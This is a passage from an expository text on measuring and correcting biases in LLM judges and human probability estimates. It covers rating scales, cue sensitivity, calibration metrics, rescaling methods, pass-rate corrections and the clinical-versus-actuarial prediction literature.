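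The researchers tried this on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all far less capable than frontier models. The preferences varied with the model, the task and the range of the scale, so one measurement doesn't cover every use. The method worked better when the request for random numbers included the task's instructions. When the models rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, this version cut the mean squared error from 2.15 to 1.02, which reduces a typical error from about 1.5 points to 1.0.

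Some of the gains from removing models' preference for certain numbers came mainly from one poor judge. When five models rated how similar two sentences were, the correction raised their average rank correlation with human scores from 0.62 to 0.72. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 0.07 to 0.47, while the other four gained an average of only about 0.02. The correction also can't help a model whose ratings barely track helpfulness. When the models rated the helpfulness of chatbot answers, the average correlation was 0.13 before the correction and 0.14 after it.

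An older method, which measures the preference by giving the model an empty input such as "N/A", did better than random numbers on some tasks. Both methods could also remove a useful preference. If most summaries are coherent, a judge's initial preference for a 4 is reasonable, and pushing its ratings towards equal use of every number could make them worse. This is one reason to choose the strength of the correction using human scores.

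### Where the scale starts and ends

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on thirteen scales, changing only the scale. They then converted every score to a range from 0 to 100. The table shows average scores on three of their six main benchmarks: Arena-Hard (challenging user requests), AIME (a mathematics competition) and LiveCodeBench (a programming test).

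| Scale | Arena-Hard | AIME | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | 70.7 | 85.1 |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 71.0 | 84.1 |
| −5 to 5 | 97.6 | 68.9 | 84.2 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 67.8 | 79.4 |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 | 65.7 | 80.8 |

The two narrow scales lowered the scores most. On a narrow scale, even slight rounding changes the converted score a lot. If a judge scores an almost perfect answer at 1.4 on the 0.74 to 1.48 scale, that converts to only 89 out of 100. When this scale was widened to end at 15.74, the share of answers whose score differed by more than 10 points from their score on the 0 to 5 scale fell from 16.0% to 9.6%.

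A scale centred on zero did little harm to the quality ratings, unlike the toxicity ratings. Zero may be less confusing for quality, where it suggests a mediocre answer, than for toxicity, where it suggests a harmless sentence.

Scales that end in an awkward number can fail badly. When scores were converted to a 100-point scale, 81.5% of those given on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2 differed by more than 10 points from those given on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 16.0% on a scale from 6 to 7. Many of these differences may come from judges rounding 7.2 down to 7, which lowers a perfect answer to 80 out of 100.

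Ordinary scales matter more than one from 6.2 to 7.2, which few evaluators would choose. Moving from 0–5 to 0–100 changed between 5% and 24% of individual scores by more than 10 points, depending on the benchmark, with the highest percentage on a test of following instructions. Across all the scales, 19.9% of scores changed by more than 10 points on tasks that call for judgment, compared with 11.8% on tasks with a checkable answer.

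Not all of these changes come from the scale. Two of the paper's tests used the 0.74 to 1.48 scale, and on Arena-Hard, 28.8% of its scores differed from the reference by more than 10 points in one test and 13.8% in the other. GPT-5-mini was also scoring its own answers, and it gave those on Arena-Hard nearly full marks on the 0 to 5 scale, so almost any disturbance would lower those scores.

The labels on a scale seem to matter less than its range. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested five judge models on the same rubric, with its five levels in ascending, descending or random order, or labelled with letters or Roman numerals instead of digits. On two sets of human-scored answers, none of these changes moved the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores by more than 0.05, and some improved it. The most affected model was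 the smallest, Qwen3-8B, whose correlation on one of the sets fell from 0.50 to 0.46 with Roman numerals. But rank correlation, like AUROC, hardly changes if a judge scores every answer slightly higher, so these results could miss such a shift.

Kim and colleagues report that more capable judges are less sensitive to the scale, as do Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. But other cues can still affect these judges. One of the stronger judges in the second paper changed 14.7% of its verdicts when two answers swapped places.

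An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by choosing an ordinary scale, describing what its points mean, and using the same scale for every comparison. The same answers may score 93 on one scale and 97 on another.

### Cues that move a probability

A model's probabilities can be biased even when it doesn't write them out. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight typed decision models on choosing the better of two answers. These models return a probability for each allowed option and write no text. Seven ordinary judge models, five of them released in 2026, received the same prompts.

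Nine of the twelve tests came from CALM, an existing collection of bias tests for judge models. Each test adds a cue, such as a fake citation, to a pair of answers, one of which is known to be better. The researchers took the more probable option as the verdict and counted how many verdicts the cue changed. They subtracted the number that changed when they sent the original prompt again. If a cue changes 15 verdicts in 100 and repeating the prompt changes 3, the excess is 12. One test broke the reasoning of the better answer, which should have changed the verdict, so for that test they counted the verdicts that stayed the same. They called a model biased on a test only if its excess was above 5 after allowing for statistical uncertainty.

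All eight typed models were biased on at least three tests, and one was biased on eight tests. Every model reacted to emotional tone and to the order of the answers. The table compares these models with the 2026 judge models on four of the cues.

| Cue | Typed models with the bias (of 8) | 2026 judge models with the bias (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the two answers | 8 | 0 |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | 5 | 0 |
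| Claim that a famous model wrote the worse answer | 3 | 0 |
| Padding added to the better answer | 3 | 5 |

The overall difference is smaller than it looks in this table. Averaged over all twelve tests, the median excess was about 11 for the typed models and about 10 for the 2026 judges. The two groups also changed their verdicts on mostly the same prompts.

Turning an ordinary model into a typed one can add a bias. Telling Qwen3.8-27B that most people preferred the worse answer changed 6 in 100 of its verdicts, beyond those expected to change by chance. The same claim changed 26 and 27 in 100 for two typed models built on Qwen3.8-27B. The experiment can't show whether the extra training, the missing explanation or something else caused the increase.

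Emotional tone had the largest effect. When the better answer was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical typed model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, so it usually preferred the other answer. Some of this may be sound judgment, because both answers reached the right conclusion and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. GPT-4-Turbo may have made it less clear when rewriting it. The 2026 judges reacted to tone in much the same way, and some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict while others changed almost none. People would need to judge the same rewrites to show how much of the effect is bias.

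A test that adds fake citations only to the worse answer can miss a model's bias against them. Adding one to the worse answer raised a typical typed model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, but adding one to the better answer lowered it to 41%. The models avoided answers with fake citations, whichever answer was better. CALM puts most of its cues on the worse answer, so a model that avoids the cue appears to judge well.

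A cue can also shift the probability without changing the verdict. Under four of the cues, including order and tone, a typical typed model kept its verdict on 19–24% of the prompts while its probability moved by more than 0.10. Verdicts changed about as often, so an evaluator who looked only at verdicts would miss about half of the large shifts. The missed shifts matter if the probability is used as a score, for example to reward a model in training, or if the threshold isn't 50%.

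In most tests, the cues mainly changed verdicts that were close. They changed 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. An evaluator could therefore send uncertain cases to a second judge. But this would not catch the effects of tone, or of a citation on the better answer, which changed even confident verdicts.

Good calibration did not protect models from these biases. On a set of varied user questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.07 for D1, one of the best-calibrated typed models, and 0.25 for Solar Decide, the worst. Solar's confidence in its verdicts averaged 90%, but it was right 67% of the time. Yet D1's average excess was 11.7, higher than Solar's 7.8. Solar's lower excess doesn't make it a better judge, because it often changed its verdict when the researchers merely repeated a question.

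A judge can be well calibrated and still biased, because calibration is an average over the prompts used to measure it. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%, but marks down every angry answer. If few of the test answers are angry, the judge will still look well calibrated, but its probabilities will be wrong on a batch of angry complaints.

The order of the answers is the easiest cue to deal with. Asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities removes its effect completely but doubles the cost. That is affordable for typed models, which cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judges in this study. The tests only compared pairs of answers, so they don't show how typed models behave when scoring answers one at a time.

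### When people give the numbers

People also make large errors when they give numbers. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) reports the survey of medical practitioners that Nixon and colleagues later reanalysed. The researchers approached 723 practitioners at outpatient clinics in eight US states. In scenarios about pneumonia, reduced blood flow to the heart, breast cancer screening and urinary tract infection, practitioners estimated the probability of disease before a test and again after a positive or negative result.

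Morgan and colleagues report that clinicians' estimates before testing were too high in all four scenarios, and that how much they adjusted those estimates after a result depended on the test. According to the Lown Institute's *Clinicians consistently overestimate disease risk, study finds*, the typical estimate for pneumonia after a positive chest X-ray was 95%, when the evidence supports 65% at most. After a positive mammogram in a healthy 45-year-old with no risk factors, the typical estimate for breast cancer was 50%, when the true figure is below 10%.

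An inflated estimate does less harm when the practitioner doesn't put it into a formula. Someone who calls every 10% risk "50%" may still treat the right people if they have learned from experience to act only on patients who feel like a "50%" or more. But if they enter that number into the threshold formula, the result can favor treating people whose real risk is too low to justify it. Morgan and colleagues think these overestimates probably contribute to overdiagnosis and unnecessary care.

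The format of the question can have an even larger effect, at least for rare events. In a 2023 report, the Forecasting Research Institute described asking 912 college graduates how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. Their median answer, given as a percentage, was 5%. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance", and the median was 1 in 15 million. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a forum post criticising the institute's later work, puts the difference at a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 2% and 1 in 30 million, a 600,000-fold difference.

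The follow-up survey asked for odds instead of percentages and added examples, such as a 1 in 2 chance of tails in a coin toss and a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning. The examples of rarer events may have lowered the answers. The percentage format may also have raised the original answers, since people who answer in whole numbers can't go below 1% without saying zero.

Some respondents may also have misread the odds format. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people may think "1 in 700" is a larger risk than "1 in 500" because 700 is the larger number. Respondents who made this mistake might have entered a huge X to express a high risk. The same paper recommends giving readers a probability in several formats, and an evaluator could also ask for a probability in several formats.

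It is unclear how far the result applies to people used to thinking about probabilities. An institute employee, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, expected a smaller effect for experts, who mostly had views on the subject already, and for superforecasters, who are chosen for their record of accurate predictions. An author of the institute's later survey, replying to the forum post, described the gap as a problem with measuring low probabilities rather than with wording in general. A question about a 30% risk is therefore unlikely to produce a gap this large.

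For rare disasters, though, the answer format could determine whether a safety team acts. In this survey, the same group of people answered the same question in both formats, yet a team that acts on any risk above 1 in 1,000 would act on their median percentage but not on their median odds.

### The case for pass/fail labels

Many people who build AI products avoid these problems by using pass/fail labels instead of rating scales. They argue that this forces them to define what they want. A team labeling answers about household chemicals might write that an answer fails if it describes a dangerous mixture without a warning. With a scale from 1 to 5, the team would have to describe five levels and explain how a 3 differs from a 4. Reviewers also find it easier to agree on two labels than on five, and when they disagree, the team can usually find the unclear part of the definition. Developers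 know that something needs fixing when an answer fails, but they may not know this when an average rating drops from 3.9 to 3.7.

The exam-marking results partly support this argument, since all 60 designs in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study agreed on 429 of the 600 answers. But the judges were given the correct answers, so the question was unusually clear. Even with pass/fail labels, two designs that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time on the 47 ambiguous answers.

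Some of the extra agreement on pass/fail verdicts also comes from hiding disagreement. If 3 or more out of 5 counts as a pass, two reviewers who would rate an answer 3 and 5 appear to agree about it.

The argument for clear definitions is sound, but it doesn't require a pass/fail reply. A team can give the judge the same definition of failure and ask how likely an answer is to meet it. The resulting probability is easier to check than a rating, because the team can compare it with how often such answers fail. A rating of 3 out of 5 doesn't predict any failure rate unless somebody has worked out how often answers with that rating fail.

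People can label a sample of answers pass or fail, using a written definition, while the AI judge gives each answer a probability of failing. Comparing these probabilities with the labels shows whether the judge's estimates are too high or too low.

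## Correcting a judge against known answers

Checking whether a judge's estimates are calibrated requires items with known answers, usually labelled by people. Estimates are calibrated if they match how often the items turn out to be true cases. Suppose a judge has estimated how likely each of ten answers is to be unsafe, and reviewers have labelled the same ten.

| Judge's estimate | Answers | In fact unsafe | Share unsafe | Gap |
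|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | 10 points |
| 60% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 40 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between an estimate and the share of true cases among the answers given that estimate, weighted by the number of those answers. Here it is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.25. Real estimates take many values, so evaluators first sort them into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare the average estimate in each bin with the share of true cases in that bin.

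The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which counts as 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. In the top row, the four unsafe answers contribute 0.01 each and the safe one 0.81. In the bottom row, the unsafe answer contributes 0.16 and the four safe ones 0.36 each. Dividing the total of 2.45 by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.245. Lower is better, and these estimates are barely better than a constant estimate of 50%, which would score 0.25.

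Yet the judge ranks the answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.80. Replacing 90% with 80% and 60% with 20% leaves the AUROC unchanged but lowers the calibration error to zero and the Brier score to 0.16. Decisions improve too. A 50% threshold applied to the original estimates flags all ten answers, five of them wrongly, while applying it to the corrected ones results in only two mistakes. A real correction would need many more than ten labels, as well as testing on other answers, because the calibration error is bound to be zero on the answers used to fit it.

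A low calibration error isn't enough to make a judge useful. A judge that always gives 50% is perfectly calibrated on these ten answers, because half of them are unsafe, but it can't tell the safe answers from the unsafe ones. The Brier score also penalises that failure, so the two measures can rank judges differently. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) compared two ways of turning scores for search results into probabilities. On one benchmark, a simple logistic regression had the lower calibration error, 0.007 against 0.017, but the more elaborate model had the lower Brier score on 97.8% of queries.

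### Good rankings with bad probabilities

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) found this combination in most of the 17 language models it tested, all now far behind the frontier. The researchers turned US census records into short descriptions and asked the models whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. They obtained each model's estimate in two ways, by reading the token probabilities for a multiple-choice question and by separately asking for the probability as a number. The table shows three chat models and, for comparison, a logistic regression trained on 1.5 million records.

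| Model | AUROC (choice) | Calibration error (choice) | Accuracy (choice) | AUROC (number) | Calibration error (number) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 0.24 | 74% | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.86 | 0.27 | 69% | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.84 | 0.61 | 37% | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.03 | 74% | – | – |

Gemma ranked people better than the logistic regression did, but it was right only 37% of the time, because it gave almost everyone a high probability of earning more than $50,000.

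Training models to follow instructions seems to have made the multiple-choice probabilities worse. Before that training, the probabilities clustered around 50%. Afterwards they were often close to 0% or 100%, even when the description gave too little information to settle the question. Asking for a number improved the calibration of most chat models, but the numbers ranked people slightly less well. This is consistent with the hospital studies, where written numbers also gave weaker rankings.

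Newer models can still be badly calibrated. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) asked Muse-Glimmer-30B, Meta's 2026 open model, how confident it was that people would prefer the first of two answers. The researchers checked its calibration in groups defined by the answers' order, length or model family, and found strong evidence of miscalibration in 9 of 14 tests. Anyone using an AI judge therefore has to measure that judge's calibration on the task at hand.

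### Rescaling the estimates

Logistic rescaling, also called Platt scaling, stretches and shifts the estimates. It converts an estimate p into log-odds, multiplies them by a, adds b, and converts the result back into a probability p′:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b

The correction keeps the estimates in the same order as long as a is positive. In the ten-answer example, a = 1.55 and b = −2.01 turn 90% into 80% and 60% into 20%. The same a and b can also correct estimates that were not in the sample, such as 75%, which becomes 42%.

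This kind of correction has few parameters to fit, so it can work with few labels. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted corrections for six judge models using 20 to 320 human labels. Even a plain logistic regression on the judges' probabilities was more accurate and better calibrated than the raw probabilities.

Temperature scaling is a simpler method that sets b to zero and divides the log-odds by a single number, the temperature. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports near-perfect calibration for a small judge at a temperature of 1.75, which turns an estimate of 90% into 78%. An estimate of 50% always stays at 50%, so temperature scaling can correct overconfidence but not a bias towards "unsafe".

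Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing curve that best matches the labels. Suppose a judge estimates a 50% chance of being unsafe for ten labelled answers, 60% for another ten and 70% for a third ten, and the shares that are actually unsafe are 30%, 20% and 60%. The first two shares are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both groups 25%. It never reverses the order of two answers, but merging creates ties, which can reduce the judge's ability to rank. According to *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), isotonic regression can correct errors that don't follow a logistic curve, but it has more variance. It therefore suits larger samples.

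*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 330 expert-panel evaluations to correct three judge models that scored diagnoses more strictly than the experts. It fitted a separate isotonic curve for each judge on each of four criteria. The average difference from the experts fell to zero, which the method guarantees on the data used for fitting, and the judges agreed with each other much better. But the correction raised every score while the maximum stayed at 5, so the scores moved closer together.

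Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested isotonic regression on five chatbot configurations answering 4,961 prompts. They treated GPT-5's ratings as the truth and used them for as few as 5% of the prompts, about 250. With an adjustment for answer length, the corrected scores ranked 99% of pairs of configurations correctly. In 50 runs, the 95% confidence intervals around the uncorrected averages never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

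### Using the judge's explanation

A rescaled score can't separate two answers that the judge scored the same, but the judge's written explanation may contain information that the score left out. *Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2025) predicts human ratings from a weighted sum of the judge's score and an embedding (a list of numbers that represents text) of its explanation.

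Fitting the weights to about 860 human ratings of summaries, on a scale from 1 to 7, reduced the mean squared error of Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter judge, from 6.35 to 2.63. A typical error fell from 2.5 points to 1.6. Most of that gain came from learning the average human rating, since always predicting that average without using the judge would have given a mean squared error of 2.87.

This correction can change the ranking, because it uses more than the score. The rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.32 to 0.29 on the summaries, but rose from 0.15 to 0.24 on ratings of how helpful chatbot answers were. The approach did better at choosing between a good answer and a subtly flawed one, where a version designed for comparisons raised Prometheus's accuracy from 65% to 78% with about 680 labelled pairs. Fitting the correction for the summaries took less than a minute on one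 graphics processor, while retraining the judge took 14 minutes.

The method in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* uses embeddings of the two answers to look for groups of comparisons in which the judge is overconfident or underconfident. It corrects all these groups together, aiming for what is called multicalibration. Across five datasets of 709 to about 74,000 comparisons, it reduced the worst group's calibration error by a median of 64% for answer order, 60% for length and 46% for model family. In all 14 tests, it beat methods that apply one correction to every comparison. Muse-Glimmer's accuracy also rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, with the largest gains on the largest datasets. Telling the method which answer was longer cut the remaining length error by another 43–49% on the three largest datasets, so it helps to specify known biases.

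### Correcting a pass rate

Since these methods work on scores or probabilities, it may seem that only estimates can be debiased. But evaluators can also correct an average of verdicts. Suppose a judge passes or fails each answer, and correct answers count as the true cases. The observed pass rate then mixes deserved passes, which depend on the judge's sensitivity, with undeserved ones, which depend on its specificity:

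observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. Lee and colleagues developed it for judge models in a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026.

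If a judge passes 70% of answers and has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, the true share of correct answers is (0.7 + 0.6 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.3/0.5, or 60%. Out of 100 answers, 60 are correct, and the judge passes 54 of them. It also passes 16 of the 40 incorrect ones, for a total of 70 passes.

The formula can correct the bias in an average of verdicts, but it doesn't show which 16 passes are mistakes. A passed answer has a 54/70, or 77%, chance of being correct, and a failed one has a 6/30, or 20%, chance. The verdicts allow only these two estimates, so an evaluator who decides to release only answers that are at least 90% likely to be correct can't use the verdicts to find any, but might find some using probabilities.

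The correction also needs many human labels. By Lee and colleagues' formula for its uncertainty, labelling 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers in this example would give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, however many answers the judge grades. Labelling 200 randomly chosen answers without using the judge would give a margin of about 7 points. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Their analysis implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85% on both to beat human labels alone, even when the true rate is 50%, the most favourable case.

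The correction also greatly magnifies any error in the measured sensitivity and specificity when the judge is weak, because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is close to zero for a judge barely better than chance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives an example from biology questions, on which Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points below Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with the same pair of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, because the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. With separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

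A method called PPI++ did better. It starts from the average of the human labels and adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the new answers and on the labelled ones. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse, so the method then relies more on the human labels. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimated lead of 15 points was too large.

The correction doesn't help if the judge reports no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch from AI agents that handle transactions, in which the judge found no failures but recognised only about a fifth of known failure patterns. If the judge never raises false alarms, the formula estimates the true failure rate as zero whenever the observed rate is zero, however low the judge's sensitivity. Only human checks could reveal failures that the judge doesn't recognise.

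### Modelling the gap between judges and people

Maia Polo and colleagues built a model, called Bridge, of why judges and people disagree. They assume that people's opinion of an answer depends on a hidden score, H, and that the judge's score is

J = β × H + γ × X

where X is a feature of the answer, such as its length, β adjusts for the judge's use of the scale, and γ measures how much the feature sways the judge compared with people. For a pass/fail question, J is the log-odds of the judge's probability of a pass. Fitting the model to human labels gives β, γ and the cut-offs at which people move from one rating to the next. Without any features, the pass/fail version is the same as logistic rescaling.

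The model can test several features at once. On Chatbot Arena, all six judges gave longer answers less credit than people did. For GPT-4.1, γ for length was −0.54, so when people liked two answers equally, the odds that GPT-4.1 preferred one were about 42% lower if it was longer by one standard deviation. Compared with people, the judges also gave less credit for creative, engaging answers and more for bold text.

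These results are compatible with the common finding that judges favour long answers, because a judge can like length and still like it less than people do. In that case, removing the judge's preference for length would move it further from human preferences. The model doesn't show whether the judge or people are right, since people may give too much credit for length. It also doesn't show what would happen if somebody lengthened an answer, because Maia Polo and colleagues only compared existing answers. They found no significant gaps on technical questions, though with a smaller sample.

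### When the known answers mislead

A correction can fail when the mix of answers changes. In the ten-answer example, half the answers were unsafe, and so were 80% of those with an estimate of 90%. Suppose the judge treats safe and unsafe answers as before, but only a tenth of new answers are unsafe. Unsafe answers are still four times as likely as safe ones to get an estimate of 90%, so the odds that an answer with that estimate is unsafe are 4 × 1/9, which is a probability of 31%. An evaluator who kept using 80% would flag far too many answers. Lee and colleagues point out that the formula for pass rates doesn't have this weakness, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many answers are correct.

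A correction can fail if the judge treats new answers differently from those used to fit it. When Landesberg and Narayan applied their curve to a chatbot that they had told to be unhelpful, the corrected scores were 0.31 too high on average. They recommend labelling a small sample from every new system, and either refitting the curve or reporting no score if the average error isn't close to zero. Researchers don't always have such a sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs of review comments to correct a judge's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The labelled set contained no pairs in which people had written both comments, so the researchers had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for those pairs.

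Rescaling also can't undo the effect of cues, such as an angry tone, that sway the judge on individual items. An evaluator who knows about a cue can group the answers by it and correct each group separately. Lee and colleagues suggest doing this with answer length, estimating sensitivity and specificity separately for different lengths. An evaluator can also correct scores separately for different groups of people. In the income test, the instruction-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B scored Black people 0.17 lower on average than Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. A single correction curve for everyone would leave much of that gap.

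All these methods treat the labels as the truth. If half the answers that receive a given estimate are unsafe, but reviewers miss a fifth of the unsafe ones, the corrected estimate will be 40% instead of 50%. The calibration will still look perfect because the calibration error is computed from the same labels. Using a stronger model to supply the labels, as Landesberg and Narayan did, calibrates the judge to that model's opinions, including any biases the two share.

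Sometimes no single label is right, because reasonable people disagree. Lee and colleagues assume that such disagreement has been resolved beforehand. Suppose 60% of reviewers would call an answer unsafe. If the labels are majority votes from a large panel, a well-calibrated judge that identified this split should give a probability of "unsafe" close to 100%. If each label comes from one randomly chosen reviewer, it should give 60%. A 70% threshold would flag the answer in the first case and pass it in the second.

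## Fixed rules and expert judgment in clinical and actuarial prediction

When a decision depends on several pieces of information, somebody has to combine them, so correcting a single estimate is not enough. A psychiatrist advising a parole board may know a prisoner's age, offence, previous convictions and behaviour in prison. She can weigh these facts in her head to form an overall impression, or give each fact points and add up the points. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared these methods in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, and researchers have tested them against each other ever since.

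### The same facts, combined in two ways

Meehl's question was how to combine the facts, not how to collect them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) explains that clinical combination relies on a person's informal thinking. Mechanical combination uses a fixed procedure, such as an equation or a points total, which always gives the same result for the same facts. Those facts can include subjective judgments, such as a psychiatrist's opinion of a patient.

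The earliest comparison Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois. He counted how many of 21 factors, such as the type of crime and the number of previous offences, were favourable or unfavourable in each case. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. This may be partly because the psychiatrists used a different threshold for predicting failure, not because their judgment was poorer.

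In a 1941 study, Wittman used a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many items were psychiatrists' own interpretations, including whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 85% of the patients who did not improve, compared with 49% for the psychiatric staff. For patients who recovered fully, the figures were 90% and 52%. The psychiatrists' opinions evidently helped predict outcomes, but the staff did poorly when they combined such opinions in a meeting.

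Extra information doesn't necessarily help the expert. In 1943, Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted students' grades from an aptitude test and their high school record. The counsellors had both, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

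### What the meta-analyses found

Meehl's book covered about 20 comparisons, and the mechanical method did at least as well as expert judgment in all of them. Grove and four colleagues later searched for every study published in English since the 1920s that had tested both methods on health or human behaviour. They found 136 studies containing 617 comparisons and published the full analysis in 2000.

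Grove and Meehl counted the median difference in a study as meaningful if it was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the mechanical method did better in 64 studies, clinicians did better in eight, and the two did about equally well in the other 64. Clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. Their experience and training made little difference, and the eight studies where they did better had nothing obvious in common. A later meta-analysis for counselling psychologists found statistical methods 13% more accurate, based on 48 effect sizes from its most rigorous studies.

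The gap can be larger in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies. In each study, fixed rules and experts used the same or very similar information, though the experts sometimes had more. The table shows the average correlation between the predictions and what happened.

| Outcome | Fixed rule | Expert judgment |
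|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Academic grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Neither method predicts job performance well. The rules' predictions explain about 19% of the variation between workers, and the experts' predictions about 8% (the squares of the correlations). Still, Kuncel and colleagues estimate that an employer that hires 30% of applicants loses a quarter of the benefit of its selection system by combining the information informally.

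Many of the rules were tested on the same people used to fit their weights, which makes a rule look better than it is. The researchers corrected for this, and under their strictest correction the rules lost their advantage for two of the five outcomes, though the experts did not outperform them.

### Why equal weights work

A fixed rule doesn't need fitted weights. Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that people can often put every item on the same scale and add them up.

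Dawes describes two applicants to a graduate programme. One scored 750 on the entrance exam and has a grade average of 3.3, while the other scored 680 and has an average of 3.7. Adding the raw numbers would make the grades almost irrelevant, because exam scores differ by hundreds of points and grades by tenths. Each number first has to be standardised, which means expressing it as a number of standard deviations above or below the applicants' average. Suppose applicants average 650 on the exam with a standard deviation of 75, and 3.5 on grades with a standard deviation of 0.2.

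| | Exam, standardised | Grades, standardised | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | (750 − 650)/75 = 1.33 | (3.3 − 3.5)/0.2 = −1.00 | 0.33 |
| Second applicant | (680 − 650)/75 = 0.40 | (3.7 − 3.5)/0.2 = 1.00 | 1.40 |

With equal weights, the second applicant scores well above the first. If the exam counts twice as much as the grades, the second applicant still leads, but only by 1.80 to 1.67. The first applicant leads only if the exam counts more than about 2.1 times as much as the grades.

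Adding items works because each one contributes some information, while their errors partly cancel. If M standardised items each have a correlation of v with the outcome, and of r with one another, then the correlation between their sum and the outcome is

M × v / √(M + M(M − 1) × r)

Three items with v = 0.30 and r = 0.20 give 0.90/√4.2, or 0.44, so the sum is a much better predictor than any one of them. If the items largely repeat one another, with r = 0.90, the result is only 0.31.

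The exact weights matter little as long as each has the right sign. If two items are uncorrelated, a score that counts the first twice as much as the second correlates 0.80 with a score that does the reverse. If the items correlate 0.50, the two scores correlate 0.93.

Dawes also summarises tests of four ways to make the same prediction. Researchers can imitate a judge by fitting a formula to the judge's past predictions, so it uses the judge's weights but applies them the same way every time. They can also use equal weights, or fit the weights to actual outcomes. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcome.

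| Prediction | Judges | Formula with judges' weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The formula that imitated the judges predicted more accurately than they did every time. Both used the same weights on average, so the improvement comes from consistency. A person might give exam results more weight on Monday than on Tuesday, and this inconsistency makes predictions worse. Kuncel and colleagues cite evidence that such departures from a judge's usual weights add almost no insight.

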